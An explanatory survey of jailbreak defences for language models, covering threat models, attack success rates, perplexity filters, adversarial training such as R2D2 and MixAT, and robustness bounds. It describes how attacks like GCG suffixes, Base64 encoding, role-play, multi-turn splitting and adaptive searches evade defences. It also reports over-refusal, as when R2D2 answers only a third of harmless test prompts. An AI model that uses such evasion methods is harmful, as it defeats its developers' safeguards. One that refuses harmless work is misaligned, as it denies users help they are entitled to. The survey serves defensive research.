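# Jailbreak defences that do not depend on knowing the attack

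## What does a jailbreak defence assume about the attack?

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as working instructions for a weapon. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as stories or role-plays. Search programs find others, which may end in a string of near-random characters. Others translate a request into a language in which the model had little safety training, or spread it over several turns that each look harmless. In a prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The two can overlap, and Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy.

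Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters, put the attacker's aim in a formula. Fix a harmful goal G. The attacker looks for the prompt P that maximises

Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True],

where R is the model's response to P, and JUDGE is a function that returns True when the response achieves the goal. The formula has a probability in it because models pick their words partly at random. P ranges over every finite string of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of just twenty tokens, so no defender can list the bad ones, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) adds that the space of jailbreaks changes quickly as well as being open-ended. Every defence therefore has to bet on something: what attackers will send, what they want, or what sets their prompts apart from everyone else's.

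### How models refuse, and where a defence can sit

After a model's main training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, roughly in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual mixture as ordinary questions with ordinary answers, plus some harmful requests paired with refusals. It cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples and the model still responded safely to about 95% of plainly harmful prompts. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

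The training reward matters a good deal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed it with GPT-5. Earlier training had centred on whether the model complied with or refused the right prompts. The newer reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, each rated between 0 and 1, so an answer that clearly breaks the policy scores zero however useful it is. OpenAI made the change because the earlier approach was brittle. The team gave o3, an earlier model, two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered the drier wording in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one, though neither prompt used a jailbreak technique. The model had apparently learnt something about how harmful requests tend to sound, which is only loosely connected to what makes an answer dangerous.

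How well a model refuses plain requests is thus a poor guide to how well it resists disguised ones, so Mia and colleagues treat the two as separate quantities. A better recipe for refusal training does not seem to be available either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three recipes on three mid-sized open models. No single recipe spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable by small edits.

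So developers add other defences. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model and can block it. An output filter checks the response before it reaches the user. Defenders can also change the model's training or monitor its internal representations, the numbers it computes in its hidden layers as it processes text. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a jailbreak of a filtered system succeeds only if the filter returns "allow" and JUDGE still returns True. The attacker has to defeat the filter and the model at the same time, which can be much harder than defeating either alone, provided that the same trick doesn't work on both.

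Large developers now combine several layers of defence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the running system, and offline detection after the conversation. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers are meant to catch the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

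### Measuring attacks and refusals

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden content, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that is meaningful only under a stated threat model. Their threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. They liken comparing rates under different threat models to comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another.

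The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. Translation into little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the response contained no stock refusal phrase, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded how specific and convincing the response was. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for scoring were just the request translated back into English. Early jailbreak research often used keyword judges, so its headline figures should be read with some caution. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared human labels with the verdicts of six judges more elaborate than keyword matching, and found that these judges also use different definitions of success.

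The number of attempts also matters. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without a jailbreak. It gave no harmful answers when asked each request once, but when asked each one 100 times, it gave at least one answer that the stricter judge counted as harmful for half of them.

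A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a defence should also be measured on over-refusal, which is the refusing or blocking of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. For a filter, this is called the false positive rate. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench collect prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that these benchmarks score each prompt by itself, and so miss cases where a harmless rewording flips the model from answering to refusing. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), ordinary safety fine-tuning raised outright refusals on OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts from 26.23% to 39.88%.

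Both rates can improve at once. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also made fewer needless refusals. But one rate often improves while the other worsens. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused benign questions on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. A defence is hard to judge when only one of the two rates is reported.

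### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only send prompts and sees either the output text with its probabilities or the text alone. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it, while users of a commercial chatbot normally see only the text.

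An attacker who has access only to a chat window may still know how the defence works, for example from reading the paper that describes its filter. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. The usual reason for planning around such an attacker is Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key must stay secret. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designers can still keep a design secret, but their claims of security should not depend on that secrecy, because designs leak and a leaked design is slower and harder to replace than a leaked key.

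Jailbreak defences fit this picture poorly, since many of them have nothing that works like a key. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation into the user's prompt at positions fixed by a rule, to try to disrupt the pattern on which a jailbreak depends. The paper distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of any defence, one who knows that some such defence is running, and one who knows the exact rule. Its experiments cover only the unaware attacker, and it explicitly makes no claim against the attacker who knows the rule. The rule could be called a key, but it would be hard to change, because finding it took an evolutionary search over 105 generations of 50 candidates, and every user's prompts would pass through the same one.

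A threat model should also state how much computing power and how many attempts the attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the sense that a cipher is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. This standard may be stricter than necessary for a company running a chatbot, which can watch for suspicious accounts and tighten the limits on them, as OpenAI does for Astra. An attacker who needs ten thousand tries may then not get them. A developer can't limit attempts in this way on a model whose weights anyone can download.

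### Six things to take for granted

An attack-specific defence is designed using examples or descriptions of the attacks it is meant to stop. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a clear case, a pair of filters that use databases of jailbreaks. The system keeps adding prompts from the web and attacks that its input filter missed to these databases. An attack-agnostic defence is designed without examples or descriptions of the attacks. Few real defences fit either definition neatly, because "the attack" covers several things, and a designer can rely on some of them while knowing nothing about others. The table lists six of these things for three simple defences.

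| What the defence can take for granted | A filter that flags gibberish | A model trained against one attack | A classifier of harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the attack | Text that no one would normally write | Text resembling the training attack | Any form, if the harm stays legible |
| Examples of the attack | None strictly needed | Many, generated during training | None; examples or a description of harm instead |
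| Attacker's access | Usually white-box, since gradient search tends to produce gibberish | Whatever the training attack used | Any, unless the attacker can switch the classifier off |
| Attacker's budget | Too small to search for fluent text | About what the defender spent per attack | Too small to find the classifier's errors by trial |
| Knowledge of the defence | Attacker is unaware of the filter | Attacker does not switch methods | Attacker may know the policy, but not the blind spots |
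| Harm sought | Any | Harms like those in the training requests | Only harms that the policy covers |

The gibberish filter usually works by perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds a text. Its main attraction, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that it does not depend on judging what is harmful. It would catch a garbled request for a cake recipe as readily as one for a bomb. The filter still assumes that attacks are gibberish, although it appears to meet the definition of attack-agnostic because a defender could set its threshold from ordinary traffic without seeing an attack. That assumption describes one family of attacks, which append a machine-optimised suffix to the request. The best known is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such a filter on fluent, mostly human-written jailbreaks,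 and the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 checks. The inventors of the filtering method had warned that it would miss such prompts.

Adversarial training, which trains a model against an attack, assumes that training on a sufficiently varied set of attacks will carry over to unseen ones, as Nasr and colleagues put it. Suppose a developer runs GCG on the model in every round of training and teaches it to refuse the results. The model has then trained only on suffixes of a certain length, found with a certain number of search steps and attached to the harmful requests on the developer's list. A longer search, an unlisted harm or a role-play would all fall outside that training. So far, models have generalised poorly to such unseen attacks.

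A classifier of harmful content can work from a written policy that doesn't mention attack methods such as suffixes or role-plays. OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard models for classifying text against a policy that the user supplies, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from a written account of what is and is not allowed. This approach still assumes that someone can write down in advance which content is harmful, and that the harm is visible in the stretch of text the classifier reads.

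Both can fail. Yuan and colleagues' pyrotechnics question illustrates the first difficulty, since the same answer serves a fireworks crew and a bomber. Pratap and colleagues illustrate the second. They ran 6,000 conversations in which the attacker split a harmful request over four polite turns while a monitor added up evidence of harm. The attack succeeded in 2,526 of them, and the monitor flagged 306 of those (12%). It also flagged 15% of the conversations in which no jailbreak had occurred. The published design did not specify how to add up the evidence, so the team chose its own rule. The original developers had reported stopping 93% of attacks on a different benchmark. The result therefore counts against only one version of the monitor, but it shows that a harm detector can miss most successful attacks when no single turn contains much harm.

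### A matter of degree

Most defences that claim not to depend on the attack drop one or two of the assumptions in the table and keep the rest. *AlcaTRAz* is a borderline case. Its designers used jailbreak prompts to develop the rule, but the finished rule mentions no attack, and they tested it on 22 attack types. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) proposes a detector that needs no jailbreak examples, but tests it under a threat model in which the attacker may only append a suffix to the prompt and gets at most 600 rounds of search to find it.

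*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a defence that needs no jailbreak samples and no knowledge of which type of attack is coming. It does need the outputs of the model's intermediate layers, so a business that rents a model over the internet and sees only text could not use it. It also needs a small set of ordinary prompts and another of openly malicious ones as reference points. The method works only if a jailbreak leaves a trace in the intermediate layers that the reference prompts help to reveal, so it replaces an assumption about the attacker with a substantial one about the model.

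A defence that assumed nothing could only allow everything or block everything. To treat some prompts or responses differently from others, it needs a description of which ones to treat differently. If the designer doesn't describe attacks, the description has to be of the harm, as with a content classifier, of ordinary use, as with a detector that flags departures from normal traffic, or of the behaviour of the model's internals.

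These replacement assumptions are arguably more likely to hold. Attackers can change the form of an attack overnight, but they have less freedom over the harm, because a person who wants a recipe for a nerve agent must eventually receive text from which the recipe can be recovered. Attackers also don't control what other users type. However, ordinary use drifts as people find new things to do with a model, and a detector tuned to old traffic will start blocking harmless requests. Much legitimate work in biology and computer security also lies close to what policies prohibit. *Path to Astra* concedes that OpenAI's checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. A wrong assumption about the attack usually leads to missed jailbreaks, while one about ordinary use tends to cause over-refusal, which a test that reports only attack success rates will not reveal.

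### Unseen by the defence, or chosen to defeat it

An unseen attack is of a kind that was not used to build or tune the defence. Researchers often simulate one with a held-out attack, which is a known attack that they leave out of training and use for testing. Whether an attack is unseen or held out does not depend on what the attacker knows. Someone who doesn't know the defence exists may use an unseen attack, and an adaptive attack may be of a familiar kind.

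The audit by Pratap and colleagues used attacks that were unseen but not adaptive. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models, first with no defence and then with each of five defences, several of which were designed to stop machine-generated suffixes. Nobody had tuned the prompts against any of the defences. With no defence, the average success rate was 13.33%, and all the successes came from two of the six models. With the defences, the averages ranged from 10.66% to 16.00%. Some of that spread is surely noise. Google's Gemma 4 refused all 100 prompts when undefended but complied with 5 of them behind the perplexity filter, and a filter that can only pass or block a prompt cannot make a model more compliant. Even so, the defences clearly did little against prompts that were already public.

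*Revisiting JBShield* presents an adaptive attack based on a familiar method. The target, JBShield, is a detector that reads a model's internal representations and raises an alarm only when its scores for toxic content and jailbreak-like content are both high. The attack uses GCG, a search method public since 2023, with its objective modified to also push the toxicity score below the alarm threshold. Knowledge of the detector was the only new element needed to evade it.

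A defence that stops fixed attacks can still fail against attacks that adapt to it, as an example from prompt injection shows. Spotlighting is a defence that marks the untrusted material a model reads, such as an incoming email, so that the model can tell it apart from its real instructions and ignore any commands inside it. Nasr and colleagues first tested it against the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time. They then used a search program that kept revising its attacks based on how the defended system responded, and the success rate rose above 95%. They broke most of the twelve defences they studied, including jailbreak defences, more than 90% of the time, and they stress that they needed no fundamentally new attack.

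The gap is between an average and a maximum. A test on unseen attacks estimates the average success rate over some existing collection of prompts. Wang and colleagues' formula concerns the success rate of the best prompt the attacker could find, which is what an adaptive attacker searches for. The average can be close to zero while the maximum is close to one. Failure on unseen attacks is therefore strong evidence against a defence, since those prompts weren't designed to beat it. Success shows that the defence isn't tied to the examples its designers had, but leaves open how long it would hold against someone who had read the paper.

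## Why does protection against one attack fail to carry over to another?

Training a model against one attack can usually make that attack fail, but it may not stop the next one. Researchers working on image classifiers struggled with this problem for years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, and the clearest formal account of it comes from their field. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) ask when robustness to a known kind of attack should extend to a stronger kind that the defender has never seen.

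### Source and target

Dai and colleagues define a threat model more narrowly than security researchers usually do, as a neighbourhood function N. Given an input x, such as a photograph of a dog, N(x) is the set of all inputs that the attacker could substitute for x, including x itself. A common example is the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8 steps out of 255. The definition leaves out what the attacker knows or wants.

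The adversarial risk of a classifier f under N is

L_N(f) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ],

where y is the correct label, ℓ is a loss that measures how wrong the output is, and E is an average over the inputs that occur in the world. The attacker picks the most damaging replacement for each input, and the risk is the average damage. A developer has only a finite sample of inputs, and so can compute only an estimate, written L̂_N(f).

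The source threat model S is the one the developer uses in training, and the target threat model T is the one the attacker uses. If T fits inside S, the adversary is foreseen, and low risk on S guarantees low risk on T because an attacker with fewer options can't do more damage. If T strictly contains S, the adversary is unforeseen, and the attacker can do everything the developer trained for and more. The term "unseen attack" is usually used more loosely, for any attack that differs from those used in training. Such an attack fits the definition if T combines the old attack with the new one, which makes sense because a sensible attacker would keep both.

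The developer can measure L̂_S(f) but cares about L_T(f). The difference between them has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)].

The first bracket is the threat-model gap, which comes from facing a different attack. The second is the sample gap, which comes from training on a limited number of examples. Suppose the loss runs from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for a confidently wrong one. The risk in training is 0.08, the true risk on S is 0.10 and the true risk on T is 0.60. The total gap is 0.52, made up of a sample gap of 0.02 and a threat-model gap of 0.50. More training examples of the same attack could remove the sample gap but not the threat-model gap. A test on fresh images with the same attack would give a risk of about 0.10, so it would not reveal the higher risk on T to the developer.

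### The variation bound

To find out when the threat-model gap is small, Dai and colleagues split the classifier in two. A feature extractor h turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g turns those numbers into a verdict. The variation of h over a threat model N is

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

This is the greatest distance the attacker can put between the features of two versions of the same input, averaged over inputs. The main theorem then bounds the gap:

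L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T).

Here σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The most damaging input in S(x) and the most damaging one in T(x) both belong to T(x), so the distance between their features can't exceed the maximum in the definition of variation. Their outputs therefore differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρσ times it.

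If ρ = 1, σ = 2 and V(h, T) = 0.3, the gap can be at most 0.6, consistent with the 0.50 in the example above. If the developer could reduce the variation to 0.05, the gap would be at most 0.1. At a variation of 0.5 or above, the bound is useless because a loss between 0 and 1 can't rise by more than 1 anyway. The bounds can be quite loose, according to the paper.

The larger difficulty is that the right-hand side contains T. To measure V(h, T), the developer would have to search T(x) for the two inputs with the most distant features, which requires knowing what T(x) contains. A developer who knew that could simply train on it. The variation that the developer can measure is V(h, S), over the attack used in training. To get from one to the other, Dai and colleagues assume that there is an expansion function s, for which

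s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T)

for every feature extractor the model could have, with s shrinking to zero as its input does. Given such a function, reducing variation over the known attack also lowers the ceiling on variation over the unknown one.

An expansion function provably exists in a simple case, where the features are a well-behaved linear function of the input and both attacks make small pixel changes. None exists if the developer trains on no attack at all, because S(x) then contains only x, and the variation over S is zero for every model, including models whose features vary widely over T. The same problem arises when a new attack moves the features in directions that the old attack did not. A model can be steady in the old directions and unsteady in the new ones, and no measurement on the old attack can distinguish it from a model that is steady in both. Assuming that an expansion function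 exists therefore means assuming something about the unseen attack.

The same paper's experiments show how much depends on T. One model, trained on small pictures in ten classes to withstand slight pixel changes, classified 66.65% of attacked images correctly. When the attacker could also recolour the images, accuracy was almost unchanged at 66.52%. When the attacker could instead warp them slightly, it fell to 0.76%. Dai and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty on variation over the original attack, without showing it any warped images. Accuracy with warping rose to 34.40%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. The theory therefore does lead to a better defence, but the improved model still classified only 11.77% of images correctly when the attacker could choose among all the tested methods.

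### More protection here, less there

In an older study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured the same failure over a wider range of attacks. They trained 48 image classifiers against attacks of various kinds and strengths. They also built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that developers are supposed to keep out of training. Four of the six were new, and simulated the worst possible fog, snow, compression artefacts and patterned noise. The score for each attack compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone got by training against that attack, and a score of 100 means the two are equal.

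Models with ordinary training averaged 14.0 over the six attacks. Training against a mild version of the most popular attack, which may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, raised the average to 42.3, so a fair amount of protection carried over. The score on the training attack itself was 72.1. When Kang and colleagues trained against a version that allowed changes eight times as large, the score on the training attack rose to 88.1, but the average on the six unseen attacks fell to 31.8. A developer who tested only on the training attack would have picked the model that did worse on unseen attacks.

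Adding a second attack to the training hardly helped. The best model trained only against an attack that limits the total change to the image averaged 50.7, while the best model trained on both attacks at once averaged 50.9 and took twice the computing power. Models that specialised in one attack all scored above 80 on that attack.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised a standard model's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly increased its accuracy on unaltered images. Adversarial training brings a much larger gain, but AugMix improved the score by making the training data more varied, without guessing what an attacker would do.

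### A request has no edges

An attack on an image classifier must leave the correct label unchanged, so researchers could draw a neighbourhood of allowed changes around each image. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" becomes the right answer and the attack has achieved nothing. Limiting pixel changes is a crude way of requiring that the cat still look like a cat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks have no such requirement. The model should never produce the harmful text, whatever the prompt, so any prompt is a possible attack. There is also no agreed standard for which attacks count. For example, a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text supplied by the attacker may well succeed, but it gives the attacker nothing new.

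Defining T(x) as every prompt that expresses the same request as x would give a set with no natural boundary. A request stays the same when it is translated or paraphrased. It may also stay the same when it is turned into a story, spread over ten messages, or reduced to a hint that an intelligent reader could complete. At some point it becomes a different request, and people will disagree about where that point is.

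The alternative is to let T(x) contain every possible prompt. The variation is then the greatest distance between the features of any two prompts. That distance has to be large in a useful model, because a question about tax and a request for a limerick need different responses, so the bound guarantees nothing. Dai and colleagues expected the gap to be large, perhaps infinite, for attackers with no limit on their changes. They gave this as an example of an unreasonable threat model, but it is the normal one for jailbreaks.

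The numbers in the theorem therefore can't be filled in for a chatbot, but the argument behind it may still roughly hold. If so, training on one attack should protect against another to the extent that both push the model's features in similar directions. Protection should then extend to similar attacks and weaken for less similar ones.

### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) provided an early test in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks. They used the benchmark to train and evaluate a model called R2D2, with GCG, the suffix-search method, as the training attack. GCG took about 20 minutes to find one suffix on a model of this size (7 billion parameters), far too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. The team therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, they drew eight prompts from the pool,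 improved each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updated the model.

Each update reduced the sum of three losses. The first penalised the model for giving a high probability to the harmful opening that GCG's suffixes were meant to elicit. The second rewarded it for giving a high probability to a fixed refusal. The third used ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Every 50 updates, the team reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

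*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a rival defence acting on internal representations, compared R2D2 with a version of the same base model, Mistral 7B, that had ordinary refusal training. GCG succeeded against the ordinary model 88.7% of the time and against R2D2 only 7.8% of the time. R2D2 gave much less protection against two attacks that use a language model to reword the request. The success rate of PAIR, which revises its wording based on the target's replies, fell only from 69.5% to 59.9%. That of TAP-Transfer, which reuses rewordings developed against a different model, fell from 85.8% to 68.7%. R2D2 thus blocked about nine in ten of the GCG attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only about one in five of the TAP-Transfer attacks and one in seven of the PAIR attacks.

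The two models differed in training history as well as in exposure to GCG, since R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues had made a closer comparison with Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base with much of the same code. On the benchmark's standard requests, GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% on Zephyr to 0.0% on R2D2, while PAIR's fell from 69.2% to 57.2% and TAP-Transfer's from 88.7% to 67.9%. The pattern is the same, so the difference in training history probably doesn't explain it.

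Some protection did spread, however. The success rate of AutoPrompt, another program that searches for effective strings of tokens, fell from 78.6% to 0.0%, as expected given how closely it resembles GCG. More surprisingly, the success rate of jailbreaks written by people fell from 82.9% to 5.3%, although they look nothing like GCG suffixes. Over-refusal may be part of the reason. *MixAT* (2025), which tested R2D2 alongside newer methods, found that R2D2 answered only 33.6% of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest, compared with 98.8% for Zephyr. A model that refuses most suspicious-sounding prompts will stop many well-known jailbreaks without having learnt much about them. PAIR and TAP can keep rewording a request until it no longer sounds suspicious, which might be why they still succeeded.

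### Abilities that refusal training never reached

A year before R2D2, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation based on the training data. A model's main training covers far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training, so the model learns many abilities that no safety example exercises. On some prompts, the model can still understand and follow instructions, but its habit of refusing does not carry over. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation.

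Their main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learn the encoding from web text, but their safety training probably contained few harmful requests written in it. In a test on 32 harmful requests, a Base64 attack succeeded on 34% with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude v1.3, both leading models at the time. It succeeded on only 3% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model mostly couldn't make sense of the encoded text, which left 91% of the outcomes unclear.

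This suggests that T(x), the target set in language, extends roughly as far as the model's ability to recover the request from the prompt. It grows whenever a developer trains a more capable model, even if attackers have learnt nothing new, while the source set S grows only when someone adds to the safety training. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that scale alone will not solve the problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

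Claude v1.3 also showed how narrow targeted training can be. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it resisted every role-play attack in the study, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. It even refused a harmless request in the same role-play. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Claude seems to have learnt to refuse the role-play format, largely regardless of the request inside it. The most successful attacks combined several simple techniques, which multiplies the number of forms a developer would have to cover and is one argument for training on combinations.

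Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect. They also describe a second cause of failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Broader safety data might fix mismatched generalisation, but it would not obviously fix competing objectives.

### Does training transfer better now?

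Training on a wider range of attacks does improve protection against other attacks, although part of the gain comes from refusing more harmless prompts. The most informative recent comparison is in *MixAT*, which tested several training methods on Zephyr 7B. One of them, PAP-AT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests that a program has reworded using persuasion techniques (PAP stands for persuasive adversarial prompts). The paper's own method, also called MixAT, starts from the same rewordings. It converts each one into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and searches for the small change to those numbers that is most likely to make the model comply. The model therefore trains on variations of each rewording, whereas PAP-AT trains only on the rewording itself. Searching through numbers also takes much less computation than searching through words,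 as GCG does.

| Attack success rate on Zephyr 7B (%) | No defence | R2D2 (trained on GCG) | PAP-AT (trained on rewordings) | MixAT (rewordings plus numerical changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 87.5 | 65.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 85.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 97.5 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 85.0 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 100.0 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 5.0 |
| At least one attack | 100.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 15.0 |
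| *Harmless XSTest prompts answered* | 98.8 | 33.6 | 94.0 | 74.0 |

R2D2 was trained on suffixes, which stopped GCG but left the model open to persuasion. PAP-AT was trained on persuasion, which stopped PAP, and its protection also extended to TAP and PAIR because they too work by rewording, but it remained open to GCG. The two models did equally badly in the row for at least one attack, which gives the share of requests on which any of the tested attacks succeeded and so comes closest to measuring the risk on a target set that contains them all.

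The figures for R2D2 differ sharply from the earlier ones. PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time here and 57.2% in HarmBench, while human-written jailbreaks succeeded 45.0% of the time here and 5.3% in HarmBench. Differences in the attacking model, the number of attempts or the scoring could explain these gaps, and the figures in the table appear to be based on only 40 requests, so it would be unwise to rely on any single one. In both sets of results, R2D2 stopped GCG almost completely, but some form of rewording still beat it more than half the time.

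MixAT is the clearest case of real transfer. Its training included no GCG suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell from 85.0% to 12.5%. One possible reason, from an analysis in the same paper, is that combining rewording with numerical changes produced prompts whose embeddings were more similar to those of GCG's prompts than either method produced alone. The variation argument would predict this transfer, since the training had already made the model more stable in some of the directions in which GCG pushes it.

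Over-refusal can't account for the whole gain, because R2D2 refused far more harmless prompts than MixAT and was far easier to break. But MixAT still refused many harmless prompts. On Zephyr it answered 74.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, and on Llama 3 8B the share fell from 98.0% to 40.0%. Adding GCG suffixes to the training lowered the rate at which at least one attack succeeded on Zephyr from 15.0% to 7.5%, but the model then answered only 56.4% of the harmless prompts, and training cost about eight times as much. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which studies models that grade or rank text, reports that MixAT brought complementary gains but that effectiveness often fell. It describes how to train models against diverse and evolving threats as an open question.

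Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that earlier methods concentrated on the wrong source of error. Those methods look for the worst small change near each training prompt, but they start from a small, fixed set of prompts. Models therefore stay vulnerable to ordinary variations, such as putting the request in the past tense or translating it, though the studies that Hu and colleagues cite for this date from 2023 and 2024. They see a past-tense request as another prompt that people might type and that the training set happened to lack, rather than as a distorted version of some original. In Dai and colleagues' terms, this makes the failure something like a sample gap, which better data could close, rather than a threat-model gap.

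To get better data, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage instead of writing only from left to right. They gave it a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts that could have led there. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained against small numerical changes around each of those 1,600 prompts. Prompts generated this way worked on other models much more often than GCG's did, which suggests that the prompts exploit something common to many models' training data.

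Hu and colleagues report that their method is substantially more robust than earlier ones against a set of attacks that includes GCG and PAIR. One of the test attacks uses the same diffusion technique that generated the training prompts, so success against it is not evidence of transfer.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most ε on a standard measure of distance between distributions, then the risk on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true risk. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the two differ by at most 0.10. As with the expansion function, the developer can't check ε, because nobody has the true distribution of prompts. The true risk here is also an average over prompts, weighted by how often they occur in natural language and allowing only for small changes around each, so it can be low even when an adaptive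 attacker could find a rare prompt that works. They defend this emphasis on common prompts as the best use of a limited training budget, and for ordinary misuse they may be right.

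## Can a model be trained to withstand attacks it has never seen?

Hu and colleagues try to defend against unseen attacks by generating a wider range of prompts. Two methods from 2024 don't train on jailbreak prompts and instead work on a model's internal representations. Latent adversarial training disturbs those representations and trains the model to behave properly anyway. Circuit breakers alter the representations that accompany harmful output, so that a model that starts a harmful answer lapses into nonsense.

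### Moving the attack inside the model

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, start from ordinary adversarial training and change one thing. Split the network, as Dai and colleagues did, into a feature extractor h and a final part g. Let x be an input, y the correct output, L a loss, and θ the parameters of both parts. Over training examples numbered i, ordinary adversarial training solves

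min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ ) ].

The inner maximisation looks for the change δᵢ to the input, of size at most ε, that does the most damage. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. Latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ].

The change now comes after h, so the search alters the internal representation and leaves the input alone.

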